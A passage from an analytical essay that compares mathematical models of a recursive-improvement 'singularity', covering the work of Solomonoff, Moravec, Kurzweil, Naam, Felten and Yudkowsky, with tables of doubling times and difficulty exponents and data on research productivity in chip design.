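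Each doubling eventually takes √(g/2) times as long as the one before, instead of g/2 times. When g is 1.5, the ratio is 87% instead of 75%. The threshold is still g = 2, where both ratios equal 1. Below it, the waits shrink more slowly, so the date is more sensitive to difficulty.

| g | Singularity with R = 1 (years) | With R = 0.1 (years) | With R = 0.01 (years) | Delay from a hundredfold budget cut |
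|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 11.0 | 21.4 | 4.7-fold |
| 1.2 | 6.2 | 16.2 | 36.3 | 5.8-fold |
| 1.5 | 11.2 | 32.0 | 84 | 7.5-fold |
| 1.8 | 31 | 95 | 282 | 9.0-fold |
| 2 | none | none | none | – |

Solomonoff's result becomes less reassuring for sponsors with little money further down the table. If difficulty rises, a human community of fixed size lowers prices more and more slowly, so waiting is a poorer substitute for spending. The delay is still less than tenfold in every row, and at g = 2 no budget produces a singularity.

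The parallel penalty λ applies here too, because the sponsor buys additional researchers. Replacing C with C^λ in the equation for x again makes the condition for a singularity β < λ.

### A budget that responds to success

The model leaves out several factors that would change only the date. For example, its machines never wear out. If a fixed percentage failed each year, the machine community would grow more slowly, but with constant difficulty purchases would still outpace losses, because human research alone keeps prices falling exponentially. The model also keeps the human community at a fixed size, and a larger one would bring the date forward.

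More seriously, the equations also leave out factories. Ord notes that Moore's law has needed more and more capital as well as labour, whereas in Solomonoff's model researchers alone bring prices down. The model's community becomes infinite for about $110 million in total, which is possible only because the price of computing falls to zero. Solomonoff identified this continued fall in cost as the critical part of the equations. It had depended on a succession of new technologies, from vacuum tubes to large-scale integrated circuits, and he saw several more coming. For technologies he could not yet foresee, he wrote, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past".

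The model's most important omission, for whether there is a singularity, is growth in the budget. A sponsor whose machines were making discoveries at a hundred times the old rate would probably raise its spending above $10 million a year. Sandberg makes the same objection to a model of Kurzweil's in which computing resources grow on a fixed schedule, asking why they should not grow faster as knowledge grows. Hall forecasts, in a chapter of *Algorithmic Probability and Friends* (2013), edited by David Dowe, that capital will flow into AI once its economic value is clear, much as it flowed into the internet in the 1990s.

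Suppose that spending rises in proportion to the size of the community, because every researcher, human or artificial, brings in the same income to spend on more machines. The spending equation becomes C′ = R·C·x. Combined with rising difficulty, this makes C grow in proportion to x^(1 + β) instead of x^((1 + β)/2). The percentage growth rate of x is then proportional to x, whatever the value of β, so there is a singularity however steeply difficulty rises. Even at constant prices, the community would grow exponentially by buying copies of itself, and any progress in hardware makes that growth faster. If spending rises only as the square root of the community's size, the threshold moves but remains, and a singularity requires β < 2, or g below 4.

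A smaller fixed budget therefore delays the singularity without preventing it, but whether a singularity happens at all can depend on how the budget changes with progress. Sandberg describes a similar result in economic growth models, where capital and past innovation can together produce explosive growth that neither would produce alone.

In this version, where the budget is proportional to the community, spending also becomes infinite when the community does. Hall objects that models of this type consume unlimited physical resources in a finite time, because they assume a fixed outlay for each generation of machines and the generations come ever faster. The objection applies to this version but not to Solomonoff's, whose fixed yearly budget adds up to a finite total by any date. Real spending would be limited, at least by the size of the economy. Once it reached that limit, R would be constant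 again, and a singularity would again require g to be below 2.

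## Other laws of rising difficulty: Moravec, Kurzweil and Naam

A constant g means that every doubling is harder than the last by the same factor, but in real research that factor may vary. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) compared several alternative laws. Research adds to world knowledge (W), and each law is a different guess about how much computer speed (V) a given amount of knowledge provides.

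### Moravec's equations

The most optimistic law is V = exp(W), in which every fixed addition to knowledge multiplies speed by the same factor. If a constant number of humans add knowledge at a steady rate, W grows linearly and V exponentially, which is Moore's law. If computers do the research instead, knowledge grows in proportion to their speed:

dW/dt = V = e^W, with the solution V = −1/t.

Here t is negative and rises to zero, where V becomes infinite. This is the smooth equation Yudkowsky used in 2008, with W in place of subjective time, so difficulty is constant (g = 1).

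Moravec thought it more realistic to assume that humans would keep working at a steady pace while computers gradually overtook them. The equation becomes dW/dt = 1 + V, and its solution, V = 1/(e^(−t) − 1), involves no handover from humans to computers. Suppose that humans alone would double computer speed every two years. Once computers contribute as much as humans (V = 1), the singularity is two years away, compared with 2.9 years if humans stopped work then. When computers contribute only a hundredth as much as humans, the singularity is 13.3 years away, and the doubling time is one week short of two years. In this model, a steady Moore's law therefore doesn't indicate that a singularity is far off.

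Moravec called V = exp(W) "surely too optimistic". The formula treats innovations as independent, so each one multiplies the effect of all the others. For example, a better sorting algorithm might halve the computation a task needs, a simpler processor design might get twice the computation from the same number of logic gates, and a new circuit technology might fit twice as many gates into the same space. Together these give an eightfold gain. But much new knowledge makes older knowledge obsolete or dilutes its effect, and searching through a growing body of knowledge may take more and more computation.

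Moravec therefore weakened the law to V = exp(√W). To double speed (V) N times, knowledge (W) must now grow in proportion to N². The squares are 1, 4, 9 and 16, so successive doublings need 1, 3, 5 and 7 units of research, rising by a fixed amount each time instead of a fixed factor. If W starts from zero at the handover and the first doubling takes two years, the second needs six subjective years, which take three calendar years at double speed. The next three doublings take 2.5, 1.75 and 1.125 years, and the whole infinite series takes twelve years.

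The second doubling needs three times as much research as the first, so g starts at 3, well above the threshold of 2. It then falls to 1.67, 1.4 and on towards 1, so there is still a singularity. With V = exp(W^¼), which Moravec also tried, the research needed rises as 1, 15, 65, 175, and each doubling takes longer than the last until the fifth, which takes 46 years. Progress would appear to slow for well over a century, but the process still reaches infinity 300 years after the handover.

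Moravec found that V = W² also leads to a singularity. This law holds, for example, if knowledge makes each computer faster and also makes computers more numerous, both in direct proportion, so that total computing power rises as the square of knowledge. Doubling V then requires W to grow by a factor of √2, so g is constant at 1.41, and the singularity comes 6.8 years after the handover. Growth slows to an exponential only in the border case, V = W, where knowledge must double for speed to double and g = 2.

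### Between exponential growth and a singularity

Moravec had expected the region between V = W and V = W² to be tame, and was surprised to find that a singularity appears somewhere inside it. He returned to the problem four years later. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, wrote a power slightly above 1 as (n + 1)/n and solved

dx/dt = x^((n+1)/n), starting from x = 1.

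The solution is x = (n/(n − t))^n, which becomes infinite at t = n. The singularity comes after one initial e-folding time when n = 1 (a power of 2) and after a hundred when n = 100 (a power of 1.01). As the power approaches 1, the singularity moves arbitrarily far into the future, but it disappears only when the power is exactly 1 and the solution is e^t.

If speed initially doubles every two years, a hundred e-folding times are 289 years. Computers would become a thousand times faster after 19.3 years, compared with 19.9 years under ordinary exponential growth, a difference that would be too small to detect in noisy data.

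Some laws are faster than exponential growth but slower than every power above 1. Moravec's example is

dx/dt = x(1 + ln x), with the solution x = exp(e^t − 1).

This is a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. Its doublings keep getting shorter, but it never reaches infinity at a finite date. Each doubling of x adds the same amount to ln x, and therefore to the proportional growth rate, so after many doublings the time per doubling shrinks roughly like 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on. This is the series from the first section, whose terms approach zero but whose sum grows without limit.

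In a stepwise version, the first doubling takes two years and the next three take 1, 0.67 and 0.5 years. Researchers work twice as fast after each doubling, so the four doublings require 2, 2, 2.67 and 4 subjective years of research. The ratio g between each doubling's research time and the previous one's starts at 1 and rises through 1.33 and 1.5 towards 2. So g can stay below 2 forever without producing a singularity, and a singularity is still possible when g starts at 3.

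When g varies, a singularity occurs if its long-run limit is below 2, but not if the limit is above 2. If the limit is exactly 2, the outcome depends on how g approaches it. For instance, squaring the logarithm in Moravec's equation gives dx/dt = x(1 + (ln x)²), whose solution exp(tan t) becomes infinite at t = π/2. Raising the whole factor (1 + ln x) to any power above 1 also gives a singularity. Moravec then multiplied by the logarithm of the logarithm, which produces a triple exponential without a singularity. He saw that this pattern could continue indefinitely, so there are infinitely many laws between the one that gives a double exponential and those that give a singularity.

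This border matters very little for forecasting. The stepwise double exponential makes computers a thousand times faster in 5.9 years, while a process with a constant g of 1.5, which has a singularity after eight years, takes 7.5 years. By year 8, the double exponential has completed 30 doublings, a billionfold gain. By year 20, it would have completed about 12,000 doublings, far more than any physical system could achieve.

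### Kurzweil's double exponential

Ray Kurzweil is the best-known advocate of the double exponential. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The points curved upwards on a scale where exponential growth looks like a straight line. Computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 and every two years between 1950 and 1966, and was doubling every year by 2001.

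These three figures are weak evidence for a double exponential rather than growth with a singularity. In a double exponential, the doubling time shrinks by a constant percentage each year, while on Moravec's power-law path to a singularity it shrinks by a constant amount. The first two periods are centered on 1930 and 1958. Extending the percentage decline from those points gives a doubling time of 1.07 years in 2001, which is closer to the reported one year than the less than half a year given by extending the straight line. But if the one-year figure is an average for the whole period since 1966, the straight line fits better. Humans did the research with growing budgets, so the data do not show what would happen once computers took over the research.

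*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, derives the double exponential in two ways. Both assume that V is proportional to W, the border case. Kurzweil calls this conservative because innovations usually multiply speed instead of adding to it.

The first derivation adds the resources that society devotes to computing, N, and assumes that they grow exponentially on their own. Knowledge, W, then grows at a rate proportional to N·V. Since V is proportional to W, the percentage growth rate of W is proportional to N, so W grows double-exponentially.

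The result depends on g being exactly 2. If g is constant and below 2, the model has a singularity even with fixed resources, and growing resources only bring it forward. If g is constant and above 2, growing resources sustain exponential growth in computer speed, whereas with a fixed research base speed would grow only as a power of time. With g at 3, speed eventually grows at 1.7 times the percentage rate of the resources.

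Sandberg's objection, that resources ought to grow faster as knowledge grows, also changes the result. If N rises as a small power of knowledge, W^0.1, the exponent in the growth equation becomes 1.1. By Moravec's formula, the singularity then comes after ten initial e-folding times, or about 29 years at a two-year doubling time. According to Sandberg, any positive feedback from knowledge to resources would have this effect. This claim is slightly too strong, because resources that rose only with the logarithm of knowledge would give another double exponential instead of a singularity. But Kurzweil himself expects better technology to expand the economy that pays for computing, and a link as weak as W^0.1 is enough for a singularity.

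The second derivation replaces the outside trend with a network effect. Robert Metcalfe proposed that a network's value rises as the square of its number of users. Kurzweil considers this an overstatement, because doubling the size of the internet does not double its value to each user. If the value to each user rises only with the logarithm of the number of users, n, the total value rises as n·ln n. Applying the same reasoning to knowledge gives dW/dt = W + W·ln W, whose solution is Moravec's double exponential. Metcalfe's square would have given a singularity, so Kurzweil's conclusion depends on how much each user gains from a larger network. The step from networks of people to bodies of knowledge is also only an analogy.

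Kurzweil knew that any power above 1 leads to a singularity, and he rejected such powers partly because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy. The same argument counts against a double exponential, which also passes every finite limit and may do so sooner than some processes that have a singularity. In Kurzweil's forecasts, the second exponential speeds up growth only slightly. He expected 10^16 calculations per second to cost $1,000 around 2023 and one cent around 2037, so calculations per dollar would double about every ten months. The next hundred-thousandfold improvement, expected by 2049, would need a doubling about every nine months.

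### Naam's quadratic difficulty

Moravec and Kurzweil disagreed about whether growth would be singular or merely faster than exponential. The science fiction writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* that it would be neither, because the difficulty of interesting real-world problems grows much faster than their size. His main example is computational chemistry. Computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of trillions since the field began in the 1950s, but exact calculations are still infeasible for molecules with more than a few electrons. Even the fastest approximate methods need four times as much computation for a system twice as large.

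If designing minds is like this, Naam reasons, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a successor 40% more intelligent than itself. That successor could design one only 19% more intelligent, and the gains would keep shrinking until intelligence leveled off at twice the first AI's level.

These percentages follow from a simple rule. Each generation gets a project of the same length and does research in proportion to its intelligence, while the research a design needs rises with the square of the intelligence it aims for. The first AI does twice as much research as the team did, enough for a design √2, or 1.41, times as good as the team's. Each later factor is the square root of the one before, so the next is 1.19. The product of all these factors is exactly 2.

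The ceiling comes from the fixed length of the projects. An AI at the supposed maximum could work for twice as long and produce a design 41% better than itself. Even if every project had to start from scratch, successive doublings of intelligence would take 1, 2, 4 and 8 times as long as the team's original project, so intelligence would grow in proportion to time.

The smooth version gives the same answer. Let I be intelligence, measured by research output per year, and let I² be the total research needed to reach it. The total grows at the rate I, so

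d(I²)/dt = I, which means 2I·dI/dt = I, and dI/dt = ½.

Intelligence rises by the same amount every year, as speed did in the earlier example with g = 4. Naam is right that there would be no runaway, but progress would not stop.

Naam also considers exponential difficulty, citing the travelling salesman problem of finding the shortest route through a set of cities. The claim that progress would stall is much stronger in this case. If each additional unit of intelligence multiplies the total research needed by e, starting from an intelligence of 1, and the first doubling takes two years, then the second takes ten, the third 313 and the fourth about 475,000. Intelligence has no mathematical ceiling here, but progress practically stops after the second doubling.

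The table compares all these laws, with a first doubling of two years in each.

| Speed or intelligence as a function of knowledge | Research for the first four doublings (first = 1) | Thousandfold gain after (years) | Singularity after (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| exp(W) | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4.0 | 4 |
| exp(√W) | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 11.9 | 12 |
| exp(W^¼) | 1, 15, 65, 175 | 275 | 300 |
| W² | 1, 1.4, 2, 2.8 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
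| roughly W·ln W (double exponential) | 1, 1, 1.3, 2 | 5.9 | none |
| W | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 20 | none |
| √W (quadratic difficulty) | 1, 4, 16, 64 | 2,046 | none |
| ln W (exponential difficulty) | 1, 10, 626, 1.9 million | practically never | none |

The first few doublings largely determine when a thousandfold gain arrives, but whether there is a singularity depends on how much research time each doubling takes in the very long run.

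Naam cites Intel as direct evidence. The company uses tens of thousands of people, and probably millions of processor cores, to design better processors, which help design the next ones. Yet the time per doubling has stayed roughly constant. This shows that better tools used by people have not caused a runaway, but it is much weaker evidence about a workforce that itself speeds up. In Moravec's model with humans and computers working together, the doubling time also stays almost constant until computers do a sizeable share of the research.

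The case for quadratic or exponential difficulty rests mostly on an analogy with other hard problems. Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* objects that results about such problems usually concern exact solutions in the worst case, whereas an AI could make do with good approximations. By 2007, researchers had found a route through 1.9 million cities that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a standard logic problem takes exponential time to solve. This weakens Naam's analogy with hard search problems, but it doesn't measure the difficulty of AI research. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) notes that it also doesn't give a faster method for the travelling salesman problem.

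### Felten's logarithmic returns

The Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten made a similar case in January 2018 on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. His first post, *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, gives two reasons to doubt a literal singularity. The first is that almost nothing in nature or human affairs grows faster than exponentially, and the second is that even faster-than-exponential growth need not reach infinity at a finite date. Moravec's double exponential supports the second point. The AI researcher Paul Christiano disputed the first in a comment, pointing out that the growth rate of the human population had risen over history from about 0.001% a year to 1%.

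In the second post, Felten turned to chess. Players' strength is measured in Elo points, and a player with a lead of 100 points expects to score 64% against the weaker one. Over more than thirty years, the ratings of chess programs rose in a nearly straight line, although computing power and the efficiency of the algorithms both grew exponentially. If designing machines is like playing chess, exponential growth in a machine's intelligence would bring only linear growth in its ability to design other machines. As an equation, CITP gives

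dI/dt proportional to ln I,

under which intelligence grows like t·ln t, slightly faster than in a straight line.

In the long run, each doubling in this model needs just under 4 times as much research as the one before. Felten and Naam therefore reach nearly the same growth law from different analogies, and that law is far on the other side of the threshold from Kurzweil's.

Felten's evidence depends heavily on the choice of scale. Elo points are logarithmic: a gain of 100 points multiplies the odds against a fixed opponent by about 1.8, so linear growth in Elo is exponential growth in those odds. Neither scale measures how much research a machine does per year, which drives the feedback. Small advantages can also add up over several games. Gwern calculates that the chess program Komodo, as of 2016, would be expected to score 94% in a single game against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, and to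 win 99.8% of five-game matches.

Felten considers the logarithmic law plausible but unproven, and argues that those who predict an explosion bear the burden of proof. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) likewise argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the hypothesis rests on growth assumptions with too little support. But the assumptions behind Naam's and Felten's slower laws are no better measured. William Hertling (2014) answered Naam in *the singularity is still closer than it appears* by comparing the question to the Drake equation for the number of extraterrestrial civilisations, which multiplies several factors that nobody knows precisely.

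### More computers and a finite gain

Gwern's main objection to Naam's figures is that they hold the supply of computing power fixed, so each improvement in intelligence is smaller than the last. Equivalently, each doubling of intelligence needs more computing than the one before, and an AI that could pay for more machines would keep improving. Naam says that his curves leave out new hardware from outside but include hardware the AI designs for itself. Neither category covers additional computers that the AI buys with its earnings.

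Whether quadratic difficulty prevents a singularity depends on how the number of machines grows. Suppose that a hundred machines do a hundred times as much research as one. If the number of machines grows exponentially, independently of intelligence, then intelligence eventually grows exponentially at the same percentage rate. If the number instead rises in proportion to intelligence, I, because smarter machines earn more, total research per year rises as I². The equation becomes 2I·dI/dt = I², so dI/dt = I/2, which is also exponential growth but doesn't require an independent trend in the number of machines. If the number rises faster than in proportion to intelligence, for example as I^1.1, the model has a singularity despite quadratic difficulty.

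Gwern also rejects Naam's demand that intelligence reach "escape velocity". Neither Good nor Vinge required improvement to continue forever, and a process that stops well above the human level would still put events beyond human control. Gwern compares it to a runaway train, which escapes its operators without approaching the speed of light. Evolution also had large effects despite diminishing returns. A human brain has about 113 times as many neurons as a cat's. Gwern doubts that humans are anywhere near 113 times as smart, but the difference was enough for them to take over the planet.

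Naam's own numbers support this point. In his model, the first AI is twice as intelligent as the entire team that built it, and improvement stops at twice the first AI's level. He estimates that tens or hundreds of thousands of people would contribute to such a machine, including those who developed its hardware. Even with this ceiling, the final AI would be four times as capable at AI research as all of them together.

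## A temporary halt in progress: Yudkowsky's 2008 example

In the laws compared so far, difficulty changes smoothly from one doubling to the next, but real technologies sometimes stop improving for years and then resume. Yudkowsky worked through such a case in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, the 2008 essay that also contains the smooth version of the four-year series. If chip speeds stall for ten years of research time, the delay is ten calendar years for researchers running at human speed when the stall begins, and about two months for researchers already running 64 times faster.

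### The research curve

Yudkowsky's calculation uses a research curve, R, which gives the speed of computers, s, after researchers have worked for a given time. While humans do the research, calendar time t measures their work:

s = R(t).

For researchers who run on their own chips, speed depends on y, the subjective time they have lived through since the handover, and is also the rate at which y grows:

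dy/dt = R(y).

This step doesn't require a theory of why progress follows a particular curve. A forecaster can plot chip speed as it would develop if humans did the research forever, including any slowdowns, and then treat the time axis as subjective time.

A short stretch of research, dy, takes dy/R(y) calendar years. The date of the singularity is the sum of all these stretches:

T = ∫ dy/R(y), from y = 0 to infinity.

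If R is exponential, this equation is the smooth version of the four-year series. Its solution, y = −ln(C − t), reaches infinity after 2.9 years if speed doubles every two subjective years.

R can rise much more slowly than this and still lead to a singularity. Suppose R(y) = (1 + y)^a, where one unit of y is all the research done before the handover. The integral is then 1/(a − 1), which is finite for any a above 1. If a is 1.1, chips would improve by a smaller percentage every year with a human workforce of fixed size, but researchers running on the chips would still reach a singularity. The exponent a is the returns to research, r, so a = 1 is the same border as g = 2.

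### Ten years without faster chips

Yudkowsky supposes that if humans did all the research, chips would stop improving in 2020 and double in speed again only after a hard-won breakthrough in 2030. The research curve is flat for those ten years. Researchers running on the chips also need ten subjective years to reach the breakthrough. Their speed, s, stays at the value it had when the halt began, so the halt lasts 10/s calendar years.

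| Doublings before the halt | Researchers' speed (human = 1) | Length of the halt | Singularity after (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 years | 14 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 years | 9 |
| 3 | 8 | 1.25 years | 5.25 |
| 6 | 64 | 57 days | 4.16 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 3.6 days | 4.01 |

The last column inserts the halt into the four-year series, assuming that the next doubling still takes its usual two subjective years afterwards. If the breakthrough that ends the halt produces that doubling immediately, the net delay is 8/s years instead of 10/s.

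With constant difficulty, the halt lengthens the remaining wait by the same proportion in every row. Researchers at speed s are 4/s years from the singularity, and losing ten subjective years takes them 10/s years, so the wait becomes three and a half times as long. If difficulty is rising, a late halt matters less even relative to the time left. With g at 1.5, the singularity is still 1.4 years away after six doublings, so a 57-day halt lengthens the wait by only 11%.

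The serial speed of processors, meaning how quickly they can carry out steps that must follow one another, had already stalled when Yudkowsky wrote the 2008 essay. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) notes that it had barely risen since 2004. Chips kept gaining transistors, but these mostly allowed more steps to run in parallel. The 2008 essay gets around this by assuming that simulated brains would not yet be using all the parallel hardware they could, so extra processors would still make each mind faster. Once each mind was using as much as it could, extra processors could only run more minds, and thinking speed would stop rising until serial speed rose again.

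### Why finitely many hard doublings cannot prevent a singularity

The stalled decade is one example of a general result. Suppose some doublings are unusually hard, and the last of these is doubling number M. The waits up to and including M have a finite sum, because there are finitely many of them and each is finite. The hard doublings don't change the length of the waits after M, because each later doubling still starts from the same speed and needs the same amount of research. The whole series therefore has a finite sum if and only if the waits after M do.

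The same reasoning shows that a run of easy doublings cannot create a singularity. At g = 2, every doubling takes two calendar years. If the first twenty doublings needed no research, researchers would start out a million times faster than humans, but each later doubling would still take two years.

The proof requires the halt to end. In a comment under the essay, Yudkowsky accepted that a process of this kind could get stuck "for a billion years" if its output stayed flat. The proof also requires a finite number of halts. If there is a halt before every doubling, the result depends on how long the halts are. If each lasts ten subjective years, together they add 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … = 20 calendar years, which moves the singularity from year 4 to year 24. But if the first lasts ten subjective years and each later halt is twice as long as the one before, every halt takes ten calendar years and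 the singularity never arrives.

### Three kinds of slowdown

A halt of ten subjective years before every doubling has the same effect as raising w from two years to twelve. It makes every step six times as long and so multiplies the time until the singularity by six, whereas a single halt only adds to that time. A lasting rise in g makes each step longer relative to the one before, and is the only one of these slowdowns that can prevent the singularity.

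| Change to the four-year series | Thousandfold gain after (years) | Singularity after (years) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 4 |
| One ten-year halt after three doublings | 5.2 | 5.25 |
| Every doubling needs six times as much research | 24.0 | 24 |
| g rises to 1.5 from the fourth doubling on | 4.8 | 5 |
| g rises to 2 from the fourth doubling on | 7.0 | none |
| g rises to 3 from the fourth doubling on | 27.6 | none |

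When g rises to 2, there is no singularity, but computers still become a thousand times faster 17 years sooner than when every doubling needs six times as much research. As Yudkowsky argues, a later rise in difficulty does not cancel earlier gains.

A rise in g has to be permanent to have this effect. Suppose that g is 3 from the fourth doubling to the eighth and then returns to 1. Because g only compares each doubling with the one before, every later doubling takes 486 subjective years, as the eighth did, rather than the original two. But the waits halve again from then on, and the singularity comes after about 17 years. People watching would see five waits in a row get longer, from nine months to almost four years, and could not tell from these alone whether the singularity had become impossible or was only late.

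### A halt before the handover

Before the handover, s is 1 and a ten-year halt takes ten calendar years. Its effect on the singularity depends on what AI systems still lack. If they need chips eight times faster than the best available, each year of the halt delays the handover and every later date by a year. If the chips are already fast enough and only the software is missing, programmers can keep working during the halt, and the halt need not delay the handover. If the handover then came with six years of the halt left, AI systems working at human speed would need six calendar years to finish it.

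Yudkowsky thought software was the main thing missing. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects a long exchange between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, including the 2008 essay. In one comment, Yudkowsky guessed that a desktop computer of the time, or perhaps even one from 1996, could run a mind of roughly human ability, though he said he had no real numbers behind the guess. By 2013 he no longer expected Moore's law to play much of a role even after the handover, because an AI system could improve its own algorithms or spread to existing computers long before a new generation of chips was ready. If so, a halt in chip development would delay the singularity much less than the formula suggests.

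### The view from inside and outside

*Can Intelligence Explode?*, by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, describes an effect similar to the slowing planets in Yudkowsky's picture. Hutter considers a whole virtual society that speeds up together with its surroundings, and compares its view of the outside world to a fall into a black hole with the roles reversed. A falling astronaut reaches the centre in a finite time by their own clock, while a distant observer sees the fall slow down forever. In Hutter's case, the society inside experiences endless time while only a finite time passes outside.

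During the halt, the researchers would live through ten years without a new generation of chips. To them, the planets would appear to stop slowing down and move at a steady pace until the breakthrough. Because the researchers would be running at 64 times human speed, people outside would see less than two months without progress.

For a while, outsiders could record what was happening and replay it slowly, but they would fall further behind. One calendar year of recordings from a society running at eight times human speed takes eight years to watch at a pace humans can follow. Hutter expects that outsiders could eventually measure only coarse statistical properties. They might learn little even from those, because perfectly compressed information is indistinguishable from random noise. He doubts that they would still associate what they saw with intelligence.

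Researchers who sped up while their surroundings did not would have more time to think about each observation but would receive fewer observations per subjective year. If sensors and robotic hands limited progress, *Sustained Strong Recursion* would replace R with the research curve for that equipment.

### The dispute over weak and strong loops

Chip engineers already use computers to design chips, and one commenter, Tim Tyler, argued that Moore's law therefore already contained the feedback loop. Yudkowsky answered with an analogy to saving. Someone who earns $100,000 a year, buys a single $10,000 bond and spends the $500 it pays each year has raised their income once. Someone who holds $100,000 in bonds at 5% and reinvests four fifths of the interest increases their savings by 4% a year. Yudkowsky would tell a strong loop from a weak one by adding a windfall and seeing how much the growth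 rate changed. His thought experiment about Intel was such a test, and his guess of seventeen months instead of eighteen meant that the loop was weak.

Hanson objected that "recursive" could mean either accelerating growth or a loop of factors that each help the next one grow, and that such loops need not accelerate. He also called the model "extremely stark", because it left out the usual ingredients of even the simplest growth models. Yudkowsky replied that adding recursion meant replacing F(t) with dy/dt = F(y), which could speed growth up or leave it flat. Hanson answered that the discussion of Intel contained no such equation, and that he did not see how to distinguish a "tremendous" influence from a "fractional" one in a realistic model.

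Hanson's point about loops is correct, and this section's model illustrates it. With g at 2 or above, researchers gain the full benefit of every faster chip, and progress still doesn't accelerate. Yudkowsky had given his own example, an optimizing compiler, which is a program that makes other programs run faster. Suppose it makes itself 20% faster and uses the time saved to look for further improvements. After the next two rounds it is 24% and then 24.8% faster than at the start, and it never gets beyond 25%.

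The strength of a loop can, however, be expressed as a number, although neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson calculated it in the exchange. If the pace of research is proportional to computer speed to the power ε, then ε measures the loop's strength. For researchers who run on their own chips, ε is 1. At a doubling time of eighteen months, chips from ten years ahead are about a hundred times faster, and Yudkowsky guessed that they would speed up Intel's progress by a factor of 18/17, which makes ε about 0.012. In the smooth model, the growth rate of speed is then proportional to S^(ε − β), so a singularity requires β to be below ε. For Intel's human engineers, g would have to be below about 1.009. Even with constant difficulty, the singularity would be about 175 years away, compared with 2.2 years if the engineers ran on the chips. Hanson was therefore right that no natural line divides weak loops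 from strong ones, but the times in these two cases still differ by a factor of about 80.

A commenter named Jed, who had run an AI laboratory in Intel's process engineering division, challenged the guess of seventeen months. Jed thought that progress rose almost in proportion to computing power. Engineers depended on physical simulations to find the circuits that limited a chip's speed, and they could not simply substitute a cluster of slow processors for a fast one. Jed estimated that computers from ten years ahead would make design cycles hundreds of times faster, which implies an ε of roughly 1 for chip design. But the number of transistors on a chip depends on the manufacturing process, which requires a lot of physical experimentation, and Jed conservatively assumed no gain there. On these figures, Yudkowsky was wrong about design but could still be right about Moore's law. Manufacturing,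 the slow part of the loop, would then determine the time needed to go around it once, which Ord calls the generation time.

Hanson's wider objection was that, by his count, no more than three bursts of mutual improvement among tools had ever substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. His test case was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help people build better tools. Engelbart's team pioneered the mouse and hypertext, but it did not become radically more productive, even at improving its own tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Yudkowsky answered that if a team produces only 1% of the progress it uses, a 50% gain in its own productivity raises its overall pace by only 0.5%. Engelbart's failure, though good evidence about small teams with better tools, is therefore weak evidence about a whole industry whose workers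 themselves speed up.

Yudkowsky also argued that a process feeding back on itself should either fizzle out or explode, because anything in between would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns. In the chip model, this holds only in the very long run. Values of g slightly below and slightly above 2 give a similar pace for the first thousandfold gain, so a moderate pace doesn't require a finely tuned g.

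Another of Yudkowsky's arguments concerns the size of g. He once asked Kurzweil why a chart of Moore's law continued on the same trend after a $1,000 computer had become as powerful as a billion human brains. As Yudkowsky recalls, Kurzweil suggested in an impromptu reply that doublings might get harder at the same rate as the machines got better at solving problems. This is the border case, g = 2. Yudkowsky objects that any regular difficulty curve steep enough to prevent an explosion would also have made human engineers' progress slower than exponential.

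That objection holds for a workforce of fixed size, which at g = 2 would raise chip speed by only the same amount each year. But a workforce that doubles as often as chip speed does would produce a steady Moore's law even at g = 2. Yudkowsky suggested that Intel might spend whatever it takes to reach a certain percentage improvement. The history of Moore's law therefore doesn't show that g is below 2 unless research effort has grown more slowly than chip speed. Yudkowsky says it has, citing Carl Shulman's observation that Intel does not employ 343 million people.

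## Computer chips: research effort per doubling since 1971

Shulman's remark about Intel's payroll compares the growth of research effort with the growth of chips. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) measured both in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, and keeping up that pace took about 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. Spread over 21.5 doublings, that increase works out to about 14% more research for each doubling than for the last. In the stepwise model with w at two years, a g of 1.14 moves the singularity from 4 years after the handover to about 4.7.

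### Counting researchers by their cost

Bloom and colleagues used company accounts to add up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment from around the world. The list includes Intel, Samsung and Texas Instruments. It also includes early leaders such as Fairchild, because leaving out firms that later declined would have understated the early effort. The team then divided each year's total by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. The result, which they call the effective number of researchers, is the number of graduates the money could have hired. A firm that spends $100 million in a year when graduates earn $50,000 counts as 2,000 researchers, even if half the money is spent on equipment.

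Dividing by wages removes inflation and the general rise in pay. It also gives less weight to less talented researchers, if they earn less.

Ideas have no natural unit, so Bloom and colleagues define a constant flow of ideas as one that produces constant percentage growth. Doubling every two years is equivalent to growth of 35% a year, compounded continuously. Since that rate held steady while effort rose 18-fold, research productivity (growth per researcher) fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year.

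Their growth equation contains the same difficulty exponent, β, as the smooth model. If a technology improves at a steady percentage rate, β is the growth rate of research effort divided by that rate. For chips, β is 7% divided by 35%, or 0.2. The 2017 working paper version lists estimates for other fields, and the last column of the table converts them into g.

| Field | β | Implied g |
|---|---|---|
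| Computer chips | 0.2 | 1.14 |
| US listed companies, by market value | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| US listed companies, by sales | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| US economy as a whole | 3.4 | 11 |
| Wheat yields | 3.7 to 6.8 | 13 to 111 |
| Corn yields | 4.5 to 7.2 | 23 to 147 |
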